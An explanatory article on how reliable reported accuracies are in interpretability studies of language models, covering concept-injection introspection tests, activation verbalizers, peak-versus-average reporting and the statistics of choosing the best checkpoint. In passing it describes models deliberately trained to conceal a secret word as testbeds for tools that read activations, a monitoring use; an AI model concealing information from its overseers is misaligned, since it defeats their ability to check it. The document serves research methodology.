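# Choosing the best checkpoint and running few trials: how reliable are reported accuracies in studies of model internals?

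## What a reported accuracy about model internals is made of

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, not only its output. Experiments on large language models often report an accuracy, which is the share of answers about the model's internal state that were correct. One study might report how often a model notices a concept that researchers planted in it, and another how often a tool recovers a word that a model learned to conceal. Each percentage comes from testing one version of the model in one way a certain number of times, and another version or test can give a very different result.

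A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models below, and each layer adds the result of its calculation to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called the hidden state. "Activations" is the general word for the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can record its activations, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set out to solve this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

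The older tool for the job is the probe, a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A probe might predict from a hidden state whether the model's answer is correct, but it can predict only what it was trained to predict. An activation verbalizer is more flexible. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as a language model trained to turn another model's activations into readable text. Some verbalizers also take a question as input, such as those that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead pair the verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and train the two together until the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

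"Accuracy" can mean different things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Chalnev in which a verbalizer's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified those activations better than the verbalizer did. A description can distinguish one vector from others and still be a poor account of what the vector contains.

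### One concept-injection trial

Probes and verbalizers read activations, while concept injection changes them and then tests whether the model's answers reflect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) set out the protocol that several later studies adapt.

A trial starts with a vector for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the hidden state at one layer on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with 100 other words in place of "bread". This removes what the prompts have in common and leaves a vector that roughly represents bread, though Lindsey concedes that the vectors may carry other meanings as well.

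Then comes the injection. While the model processes a new prompt, a piece of code adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h ← h + α·v

Here h is the hidden state, v the concept vector and α the injection strength, for which Lindsey tried 1, 2, 4 and 8. At low strengths the model usually outputs a denial that anything is there, and at high strengths its reply turns into talk about the concept or garbled text. The same α gives injections of different sizes in different studies, because *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) scales every vector to length 1 before multiplying, whereas *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) leaves each vector at its natural length.

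According to the new prompt, a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. The model must then answer whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The model writes a reply of 100 tokens with some randomness in the choice of words, so repeating the same trial can give a different result.

A second language model scores the reply. In Lindsey's protocol, a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect an injected concept, and names that concept or a closely related one. It must not name the concept before claiming the detection, because a model that has already written a sentence about bread could infer the injection from its own text, without access to its activations.

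A model's "yes" is hard to interpret without control trials, which ask the same question with nothing injected. The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reports an injection, and the false-positive rate is the same share for control trials. The production models in Lindsey's study gave no false positives in 100 control trials. The vector might simply push the model towards "yes", so a further control keeps the injection but asks an unrelated question whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

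Lindsey found no such push towards "yes" in Claude Opus 4.1, a large Anthropic model. In the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Hahami and colleagues found that the push accounted for almost all of the effect. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection favoured "yes" by practically the same amount on the question about injected thoughts as on unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.999), so a detection rate for that model would have measured only the push. They switched to a task in which a lean towards "yes" doesn't help. The model sees several sentences, usually ten, and has to pick the one that carries the injection. With ten sentences, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

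### The choices behind the number

Much of that procedure could have been different, starting with which version of the model was tested. Training produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and researchers have to choose which one to test. Hahami and colleagues trained three small Llama models to locate injections, tested each model after each of three epochs (rounds of training), and reported its best epoch. For their most successful training variant, the best epoch was the second for the 1-billion-parameter model, the first for the 3-billion model and the third for the 8-billion model.

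Researchers next choose a layer and a strength. They usually try every combination of the layers and strengths on their list, called a layer-strength grid, and the highest accuracy anywhere on the grid is the peak accuracy. Accuracy can vary widely across a grid. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), the verbalizer named one model's secret word 6% of the time using activations from halfway up the model, and 41% of the time using activations from three quarters of the way up. Detection can also rise sharply with strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that Gemma 2 9B, after training for the task, had a detection rate near zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% by a strength of 2.

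These choices multiply the number of accuracies. Hahami and colleagues evaluated every third layer at four strengths, which gives 24 combinations for the smallest model. Evaluating these at three epochs gives 72 accuracies for a single training variant.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the layer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) preceded the question with a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. This raised the detection rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9%, and the false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts by hand for each task and reported results for the better one, though they chose it using a separate set of validation prompts.

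Reported accuracy also depends on which concepts are tested. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and found that they fall into an easy and a hard group. Gemma3-27B detected each of the 242 easy concepts at least 32% of the time, with an average of about 66%. It detected the other 258 less often, with an average of about 9%. A study with a list of only twenty concepts could report an average anywhere between those two, depending on which concepts the researchers chose.

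Reported accuracy depends on the scoring rule. The same paper separates the detection rate from what it calls the introspection rate, which also requires the correct concept. For the same replies from a version of Gemma3-27B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse requests, the detection rate was 63.8% and the introspection rate was 24.1%.

The last component is the number of trials. Lindsey ran 50 for each combination of model, layer and strength. The count for Hahami and colleagues is less clear, because one part of their appendix gives 10 trials per combination of layer and strength, and another gives 10 per combination of concept, layer and strength. With 50 test concepts, each combination of layer and strength would have 10 trials under the first description and 500 under the second.

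From here on, a condition is one combination of model, checkpoint, layer, strength and prompt. A trial is one question put to the model under one condition and scored right or wrong.

### Why the studies are small

Fifty trials per condition is a small sample by the standards of an opinion poll. Trial counts are low partly because researchers have often compiled their concept lists by hand or kept them short. Lindsey's main list has 50 words, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts. But lists are getting longer. Hahami and colleagues had a language model extend Lindsey's list to 500 nouns and added 500 abstract concepts.

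Models with a known secret are scarcer. To score a verbalizer, a researcher has to know what is in the activations, and usually ensures this by training the model to hold a secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on 20 models, each trained to give hints about one word without ever writing it. Torrielli and colleagues trained forty more and chose the same game because the other available tasks were too easy, too hard or impossible to grade without another language model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also uses the game. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 samples for each verbalizer and method by combining 100 prompts with three questions and only 20 secret words.

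Sampling and judging also cost money. A study that tries ten layers and four strengths, with 50 trials of each combination, produces 2,000 written replies for one model, and a judge has to read every one, sometimes more than once for separate criteria. With a fixed budget, testing more combinations tends to leave fewer trials for each. Tasks that need no judge cost less. In the sentence-picking task, the answer is a single number that Hahami and colleagues read directly from the model's output scores, so they could use 1,000 concept vectors in their comparison of untrained models.

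### How far luck can move a proportion

Suppose a model's true accuracy under some condition is p, meaning the share it would get right if the trials went on forever. A study that runs n trials sees a proportion near p, but seldom p itself. The standard error is the typical distance between the two over repetitions of the study. If the trials are independent, each contributes a variance of p(1 − p), the average of n of them has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

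standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error with 20 trials is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. With 200 trials it is about 3.5 points. Running ten times as many trials cuts the error by a factor of a little over three, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

Roughly 95% of repetitions give an accuracy within two standard errors of the true value. For the 20-trial study, that range is 38% to 82%, so the same model could appear to fail more often than not or to do rather well. With 200 trials, the range is 53% to 67%. Researchers don't know p in practice, so they use the observed proportion instead. Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With 50 trials, that proportion would have a standard error of nearly 6 points.

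The formula accounts only for chance variation across trials. It assumes that someone fixed the condition beforehand, and it doesn't measure how the result might differ with another training run.

### What the number is an estimate of

Let A(s, t, c) be the true accuracy of a model trained with seed s, saved at checkpoint t and tested at setting c, where the setting covers the layer, strength and prompt. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so a new seed gives a new trained model. A reported accuracy may estimate any of at least three quantities derived from A, and papers do not always make clear which one.

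A reported accuracy may bear on whether any setting works at all, that is, whether A rises above chance for some t and c. A low average does not settle this. Before Hahami and colleagues gave it any special training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 14.4% over the grid on the ten-sentence task, so at a typical setting it barely beat guessing. In its best cell it reached 100%, apparently getting every trial right.

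Someone who wants to use a particular checkpoint, for instance as a monitor that reads one layer at one strength, needs the value of A(s, t, c) for that combination. They can estimate it as precisely as their budget allows by running more trials on fresh concepts.

A claim about a training method is about the average of A over seeds, where the method includes the rule for picking t and c. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", the one model that a team happened to train, from the "procedure" that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds, and each run took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Extra trials on one artifact can't replace these runs, because they only measure that artifact more precisely. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report detection rates averaged over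 five seeds. This average is evidence about their recipe if each seed was a new training run, but five evaluation seeds on one trained model would only add trials.

Researchers with several checkpoints and a grid of settings could report the best result, reasoning that one clear success shows what a model or method can do. They could instead choose a condition using one set of trials, the selection set, and estimate its accuracy on a separate measurement set, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the reported accuracy. Or they could avoid choosing by score, either by fixing the checkpoint in advance or by averaging over all checkpoints.

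## The case for reporting the best checkpoint and setting

The claim that a language model can notice a concept planted in its activations is true if the model succeeds, for the right reason, at even one combination of checkpoint, layer, strength and prompt. Failures at other combinations don't refute it. Similarly, one checkpoint with the ability is enough to show that training can produce it. On this view, researchers should report the peak accuracy, because the claim depends only on the combination where the model does best.

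An average over the grid depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. Suppose a model picks the right sentence 90% of the time at 3 of 24 settings and guesses at the other 21, getting 10% right. Its average is 20%. If the researchers add two more strengths at each of six layers, all too weak to have any effect, the average drops to 16.7%, even though the model is the same and its peak accuracy is still 90%.

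In practice, many of the settings tested are useless. When Lindsey injected "dust" at high strength, the model wrote of "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" and didn't report an injected thought. Injections in late layers sometimes made the model use the injected word before remarking that it was odd, which the scoring rule counts as a failure.

Useful settings also differ between models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested seven layers and five injection strengths in each of six models that accept both images and text. They scaled every injected vector to the size of the activation it joined, which should have made strengths more comparable, but the best strength was still 0.2 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In Gemma, an injection at strength 0.1 usually went unnoticed, and one at 0.4 or more could break the required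 answer format. Testing both models at the same strength would have put at least one at a disadvantage.

The argument also applies to prompts, where researchers call the search for a working setup "elicitation". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the injection with six background texts to make 24 prompts. They measured accuracy as the average of the detection rate and the share of control trials answered correctly. For their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from 50.1% to 84.0%. The best prompt combined a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text, which few people would have picked in advance. One background text argued that AI introspection is possible. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.1% to 69.6% when the question described the injection correctly, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who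 chose that text because it helped Qwen would have concluded that Llama performs below chance.

An auditor with a tool for reading activations would tune it in the same way before relying on it. A score at an untuned default setting understates how well the tool would perform for a competent user. But tuning requires cases with known answers, and the auditor will then apply the tool to cases whose answers are unknown.

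### Lindsey's sweep and a later measurement

Lindsey compared nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, each at its own highest-scoring layer and injection strength. He drew 50 random words and tested a range of strengths and roughly evenly spaced layers. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at its best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well.

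Some of the models that rarely refuse also readily said "yes" when there was nothing to detect. To account for this, Lindsey subtracted the false-positive rate from the rate of correct identification. Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest, and none of the base models (models trained only to predict text) scored above zero.

Luck alone doesn't explain a peak of 20%, even with so many settings, though choosing the best one may have inflated the figure somewhat. Suppose the model succeeded by accident on 3% of trials at every setting, which is a high rate for a model with no false positives in 100 control trials. With 50 trials at each of 100 settings, at least one setting would reach 20% in only about one of every 5,000 repetitions of the study. Lindsey also reworded the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice without claiming to detect anything, and Opus 4.1 still had a detection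 rate of 18% in 50 trials.

Noticing an injection may be easier than naming it. When Lindsey injected random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Those vectors have no known meaning, so nobody can check whether the model named them correctly.

Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is hard to find a published repeat on the Claude models released since. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took a similar measurement on newer open models, with a blank grey image alongside the question. They asked the model what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. To succeed, the model had to name the concept as a thought without also reporting it as something in the image. At its best setting, Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 38.0% of the 50 concepts that the researchers used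 to choose the setting and for 33.0% of 100 others. It reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials that had no injection.

Gemma was the only one of the six models that the researchers found to identify injected concepts more often than ordinary steering would explain. Steering here is the tendency of an injected vector to push its own word into the output. To measure it, the researchers made the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept word 3.3% of the time in this control, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. Four other models did no better when asked about injected thoughts than in the control, and the sixth couldn't follow the control prompt.

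So the ability exists in at least one open model, at one layer and strength, with a grey image. Replacing the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object, at the same layer and strength, cut Gemma's success rate from 34.7% to 2.7%. This drop doesn't disprove that the ability exists, but a reader who sees only the peak result won't learn how narrow the claim is.

### Can training produce the ability?

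Lindsey speculated that light training might bring out introspection in models that lack it. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to detect and name a concept injected at a single token. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues tested the idea on the sentence-picking task. Their paper is a good test of the case for reporting peak accuracy because its main results table gives both an average and a peak accuracy for each trained model, both "at the best epoch".

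They first tested six untrained models from the Llama and Gemma families, using 1,000 concept vectors and running 20 trials for each vector at each injection position. Models with 2 billion parameters or more did better than chance, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama did not. They then trained the three Llama models with a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones. Each epoch used 1,000 training examples, ten for each of 100 concepts, and updated the new weights 125 times. The 50 test concepts were not used in training.

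Hahami and colleagues used six training variants. The injection was either always at layer 3 or at a layer drawn at random from six layers between 0 and 15. The vectors were random noise, concept vectors, or concept vectors with the extra task of naming the concept. They also gave every trained model a task it had not been trained on, which was to pick the sentence with the stronger of two injections.

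The table below gives the average accuracy over the grid at the best epoch, in per cent. The first number before the slash is for locating the injection (chance is 10%), and the second is for picking the stronger injection (chance is 50%).

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 / 30.2 | 14.4 / 41.6 | 16.8 / 44.1 |
| Layer 3, noise | 19.2 / 41.7 | 16.4 / 44.4 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
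| Layer 3, concepts | 28.2 / 35.4 | 22.0 / 43.7 | 22.7 / 52.6 |
| Layer 3, concepts and naming | 30.2 / 41.0 | 22.0 / 42.9 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Random layer, noise | 14.9 / 37.6 | 14.4 / 41.6 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Random layer, concepts | 60.6 / 47.8 | 34.7 / 42.5 | 28.3 / 48.1 |
| Random layer, concepts and naming | 55.5 / 52.2 | 20.2 / 41.6 | 21.4 / 44.9 |

Training clearly improved the smallest model on the task it was trained on, raising its average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Picking the best of three epochs may have added slightly to the final figure, but it can't explain a gain of 51 points. The appendix covers details as fine as the learning rate and gradient clipping but doesn't give the number of training runs or seeds, so there was probably one run per variant. One run can show that training can produce the ability, but not that the same training would work again.

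The result on the unpractised task is much weaker. Training raised accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only from below chance to about chance, though Hahami and colleagues present the rise as a sign that the training generalizes. They ran each of these trials twice with the strong and weak injections swapped, so a model that always names the same sentence scores exactly 50%. The two headline numbers are also the best results of two different trained models. The one that reached 60.6% on locating scored 47.8% on this task, and the one that reached 52.2% on this task scored 55.5% on locating.

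The averages fall as the models get larger, from 60.6% to 34.7% to 28.3%, but a defender of reporting peaks could attribute the drop to the layers where injections were made. In training, these layers were chosen at random from 0 to 15, which covers all 16 layers of the smallest model but only about half of the layers in the others, which have 28 and 32. If the evaluation covered the full depth of the larger models, much of their average came from injections at layers never used in training. An injection near the output also leaves few layers in which the model can respond to it. On this reading, the falling averages are weak evidence of which model learned the task best.

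We can't answer that question from peaks either. A peak can show that a model has an ability, but the untrained 3B and 8B models already peak at 100%, so training couldn't raise their peaks. A reader given only peaks would conclude that training did nothing for these two models, even though their averages rose by about 20 and 12 points. After training, they succeeded at a wider range of settings or did better at the middling ones, and an average over a fixed grid can reflect that.

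### Trained models that score exactly like untrained ones

Two of the 3B rows contain scores that suspiciously match the untrained model's. After training on noise at random layers, the model scores 14.4% at locating injections and 41.6% on the other task, both identical to the untrained model's scores. After training on concepts and naming at random layers, its accuracy at locating injections rises to 20.2%, but its score on the other task is still 41.6%.

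Both rows would follow if Hahami and colleagues chose the best epoch separately for each task and included the untrained model among the candidates. Any task on which training lowered the score would then show the untrained score, so the table could not show that training hurt.

The evidence for this rule is circumstantial. The table lists epoch 1 for both rows, and the evaluation protocol in the appendix mentions tests only after each training epoch. A simpler possible explanation for the noise row is that training left the weights practically unchanged. Because the answers involve no random sampling, an unchanged model would get the same accuracy on the same trials. That wouldn't explain the other row, where one of the two scores changed.

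The 8B column fits the rule badly. Three variants score 10.0% on both tasks, below the untrained model's 16.8% and 44.1%, so an untrained candidate would have beaten them. But these may not be real results, since 10.0% is the guessing rate for locating an injection and a very odd score on a task where always giving the same answer earns 50%. In a separate table of scores on general capability benchmarks, one of the three variants matches the untrained 8B model exactly (69.6 and 73.8), and the other two are missing. Most likely, these runs failed or never took place, and 10.0 is a placeholder. This too is an inference, which the researchers could replace by stating how they chose the epoch and what they did with failed runs.

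### One model with two peaks

Hahami and colleagues report a peak accuracy of about 65% for the untrained 3B model in one place and 100% in another. They do not explain the difference, but their two descriptions of the trial counts suggest a cause. The highest accuracy will nearly always be higher if each concept is scored separately, on ten trials at every layer and strength, than if all concepts are pooled at each layer and strength.

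Suppose the model's true accuracy at its best layer and strength is 65% for every concept. The probability that it gets all ten trials right for any one concept is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With 50 concepts, at least one will have a perfect score about half the time. In reality, some concepts are much easier than others, which makes a perfect score even more likely. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which uses the same ten-sentence task, lists several single-concept cells with 100% accuracy over 50 trials, including "Origami" at layer 0 and "recursion" at layer 2.

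If this explanation is right, the peaks of 65% and 100% are compatible. The 65% is the accuracy at the best layer and strength for concepts in general, and the 100% is the accuracy when the most favourable concept is chosen as well. The explanation remains a guess, because the two parts of the study may also differ in their concepts and numbers of trials. Either way, readers can learn little from a peak unless they know what the researchers took the maximum over.

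### The peak that guessing would produce

To support an existence claim, an observed peak also has to beat the peak that guessing would produce over the same grid. A model that only guesses will still score above 10% in its best cell by luck.

With K cells of n independent trials each, the calculation is short. Let X be the number of correct answers in one cell when the model guesses, and let q be the probability that X is at least k. All K cells stay below k with probability (1 − q)ᴷ, so

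P(peak ≥ k/n) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

For the smallest model at a single epoch, with ten trials and a guessing rate of 10%, the probability of five or more correct answers in one cell is about 0.16%. The probability that at least one cell reaches that score is 3.9% over 24 cells and 86% over 1,200. It is uncertain what counts as a cell in Hahami and colleagues' evaluation, and the benchmark depends heavily on the answer.

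| What a cell is | Cells | Trials per cell | Average peak from guessing | Chance of a peak of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and strength, ten trials in all | 24 | 10 | 31% | 4% |
| Layer and strength, ten trials for each of 50 concepts | 24 | 500 | 13% | practically none |
| Concept, layer and strength | 1,200 | 10 | 50% | 86% |

Searching over checkpoints further raises the peak expected from guessing. If the peak is the highest value over three epochs and 24 settings, the first row has 72 cells and its average peak from guessing rises to 37%. Guessing still can't plausibly explain a peak of 100%, since the probability of ten correct guesses in a row is one in ten billion. But a peak of 40% could be strong evidence or none, depending on the row.

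The formula assumes that cells are independent, but they seldom are. Neighbouring layers process the same concepts and sentences, so a lucky draw tends to raise the accuracy of several cells at once. Researchers can avoid the assumption by keeping the model's answers, randomly shuffling the correct positions among the trials, recomputing every cell's accuracy and recording the highest. Cells that share trials have to share the same shuffle. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of peaks when answers have no connection to injections, and the observed peak should exceed nearly all of these peaks. The procedure needs no new runs of the model.

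Shuffling rules out only luck, so a model can still beat a shuffled benchmark by reacting to any disturbance, whatever the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests for this by injecting random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, and accuracy at locating them stays below chance. In yes-or-no tasks, the injection may just make a "yes" answer more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* describes a control in which the researcher injects one concept, such as oceans, and asks the model whether it detects another, such as masquerades. The open models tested answered "yes" about equally often whether or not the question named the right concept. The peak detection rate of such a model could be very high without showing that the model can identify the injected concept.

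These controls should be run at the same range of settings as the main test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose each model's layer and strength to maximize success on the question about injected thoughts, then ran the first-word-that-comes-to-mind control only at that setting. The control might have scored higher at another setting. Even at the setting chosen for the main question, Qwen3.5-4B gave the exact concept word far more often in control trials (21.3%) than in trials that asked about thoughts (0.7%). Gemma's lead of 28 points is large, but it comes from comparing the best of 35 settings for the main question with a single setting for the control. Running the control at all 35 settings would make it possible to compare the best result for each.

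## How much choosing the best inflates the score

The highest checkpoint score can overstate a model's ability even when the model does much better than guessing. If a team tests ten checkpoints on 20 trials each, and every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score will average more than 75% over repetitions of the study. This upward bias, called the winner's curse, arises because a checkpoint is more likely to score highest when chance has raised its score above its true accuracy.

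### The expected excess

Let K be the number of checkpoints, p the true accuracy they share, and n the number of trials for each. The observed accuracy of checkpoint k is

X_k = p + e_k

where the error e_k averages zero and has a standard error of σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). A checkpoint picked in advance has an expected score of p. The highest score is p plus the largest of the K errors, and the largest of several errors averages more than zero.

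With two checkpoints, the larger error equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, half of which is 0.56σ. Picking the better-scoring of two equally good checkpoints after 20 trials each therefore adds about 6 points to the expected score.

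For any number of checkpoints,

expected excess = σ·κ_K

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

κ_K = ∫ z · K·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The integral weights each value z by the chance that one of the K draws lands there and the other K − 1 fall below it. The result is 0.85 for three checkpoints, 1.54 for ten, 1.95 for 24 and 2.51 for 100.

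If ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60% and are tested on 20 trials, the standard deviation of each measured accuracy (σ) is 10.95 points, and the best score is expected to exceed the true accuracy by 16.9 points. The expected excess falls to 5.3 points with 200 trials per checkpoint and to 2.4 points with 1,000.

The normal distribution is only an approximation, because a score on 20 trials moves in steps of 5 points. The error is small here, since the exact binomial calculation gives 16.4 points instead of 16.9. The approximation is less accurate near 0% or 100%, where the errors are lopsided. For 24 settings with ten trials each and a guessing rate of 10%, the formula gives an average best score of 28%, but the true average is 31%.

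When the total number of trials is fixed, adding checkpoints inflates the best score more than κ_K alone implies, because each checkpoint gets fewer trials. Splitting 200 trials among ten equally good checkpoints gives an expected excess of 17 points, while splitting them between two gives less than 3.

### Checkpoints that answer the same questions

So far we have assumed that each checkpoint has its own trials. In practice, a team usually asks every checkpoint the same questions about the same concepts. If the concepts happen to be easy, all the checkpoints score too high, which doesn't help any one of them to be chosen over the others.

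To see the effect, split each error into a part c that all the checkpoints share and a part u_k that belongs to one checkpoint. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, then c has a variance of ρσ² and u_k has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². The largest error is c plus the largest u_k. Since c averages zero,

expected excess = σ·κ_K·√(1 − ρ)

With ten checkpoints and 20 trials, choosing the best inflates the score by 16.9 points if the checkpoints' scores are uncorrelated, 11.9 points if their correlation is 0.5, and 5.3 points if it is 0.9.

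A team can estimate this from its own records. If two equally accurate checkpoints disagree on a share d of the n trials, meaning one is right and the other wrong, then (1 − ρ)σ² equals d/(2n), and the excess is κ_K·√(d/(2n)). For example, if ten checkpoints answer the same 20 questions and each pair disagrees on 12% of them, the expected excess is 8.4 percentage points.

A lucky choice of concepts makes every checkpoint's score overestimate its accuracy on new concepts, even though it gives no checkpoint an advantage over the others.

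### True gain and luck

Checkpoints usually differ in true accuracy, so the chosen checkpoint's lead over the average is partly real. Suppose true accuracies are normally distributed across checkpoints with a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent, observed accuracies have a variance of s² + σ², and the chosen checkpoint's expected lead over the average is κ_K·√(s² + σ²). A fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is true gain, because real differences account for that fraction of the observed variance, and the rest is due to chance.

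With a true spread of 5 points and 20 trials each, σ² is 120 and s² is 25. The best of ten checkpoints scores 18.5 points above the average. About 3 of those points (17%) are true gain, and about 15 are luck. The table below repeats the calculation for larger numbers of trials. All figures are in percentage points, for the best of ten checkpoints at about 60% accuracy.

| Trials per checkpoint | Excess if equally good | Excess if equally good, correlation 0.5 | True gain if spread is 5 points | Luck if spread is 5 points |
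|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

More trials also help a team choose a better checkpoint. A team that knew every checkpoint's true accuracy would gain 7.7 points by choosing the best of the ten. A team that runs 20 trials on each checkpoint gains less than half of that in true accuracy, while its observed score rises by far more.

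The 60.6% average of Hahami and colleagues' smallest model rests on either 240 or 12,000 trials, depending on which of their trial counts is right. If its three epochs were equally good, choosing the best would, by these formulas, have added at most about 2.7 points with 240 trials and 0.4 with 12,000. Lindsey's peak of 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 could be more inflated. If five settings all had a true success rate of 14% and each had 50 independent trials, the highest measured rate would average about 20%.

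Reporting even a single candidate only when it beats a baseline can inflate its score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect overstates its true effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors, nearly the same as for the best of ten equally good checkpoints. The same selection applies to a training variant that appears in a paper only because it beat the untrained model.

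### Measured inflation, from 20 points to almost none

Most direct measurements of this inflation come from outside interpretability. Hu and Tang measured it in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and a program kept the best-scoring one if it beat the current version on a selection set, which was reused in every round. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 questions not used for selection. When it had 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

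Their experiment also tests the theory. They used a model much like the one above, with shared errors and real differences between candidates, and took the typical size of those differences from a separate pilot. For instructions that the program accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The agreement holds only on average. On one task with 16 questions, the model predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9, though that comparison includes only a handful of accepted instructions.

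The theory covers only that first round. In later rounds, part of the current instruction's score already comes from luck on the same 16 questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, its inflation had grown to 13.6 points above the starting instruction's. Hu and Tang also found overstated gains in two existing programs for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation questions, the overstatement reached 26 points in GEPA and 7 in MIPROv2.

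Small tests cause similar trouble in reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good outputs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500 samples. This is unsurprising, because at 60% accuracy, 36 samples give a standard error of 8 points. The best score among ten equally good checkpoints would then exceed their true accuracy by nearly 13 points on average if their errors were independent. With 500 samples, the excess would be 3.4 points.

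The most direct evidence on choosing checkpoints shows much less inflation. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs in which language models learned from example answers. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and the gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was typically 3.5 points. They split the test questions in half at random 200 times, each time choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and scoring it on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half.

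So the inflation was only about 1.3 points, but it made up almost the whole apparent gain. It was small because each half contained at least 250 questions (about 660 for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) and because neighbouring checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right. If 11 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors on 660 questions, the formula would give an inflation of 3 points. A correlation of about 0.8 would reduce that to the observed 1.3 points. That correlation is a rough inference, since the observed average combines tests of different sizes and the checkpoints may have differed in true accuracy.

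In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), Zhang and Zhao found even less inflation in Orcetra, their own automated machine learning program, which tries many models on a table of data and returns the best. Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. Zhang and Zhao reran it and recorded two scores from each search, one for the model that did best on the test data and one for the model that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised accuracy by an average of 0.27 points. It made no difference on two thirds of the datasets and added 3.25 points on one.

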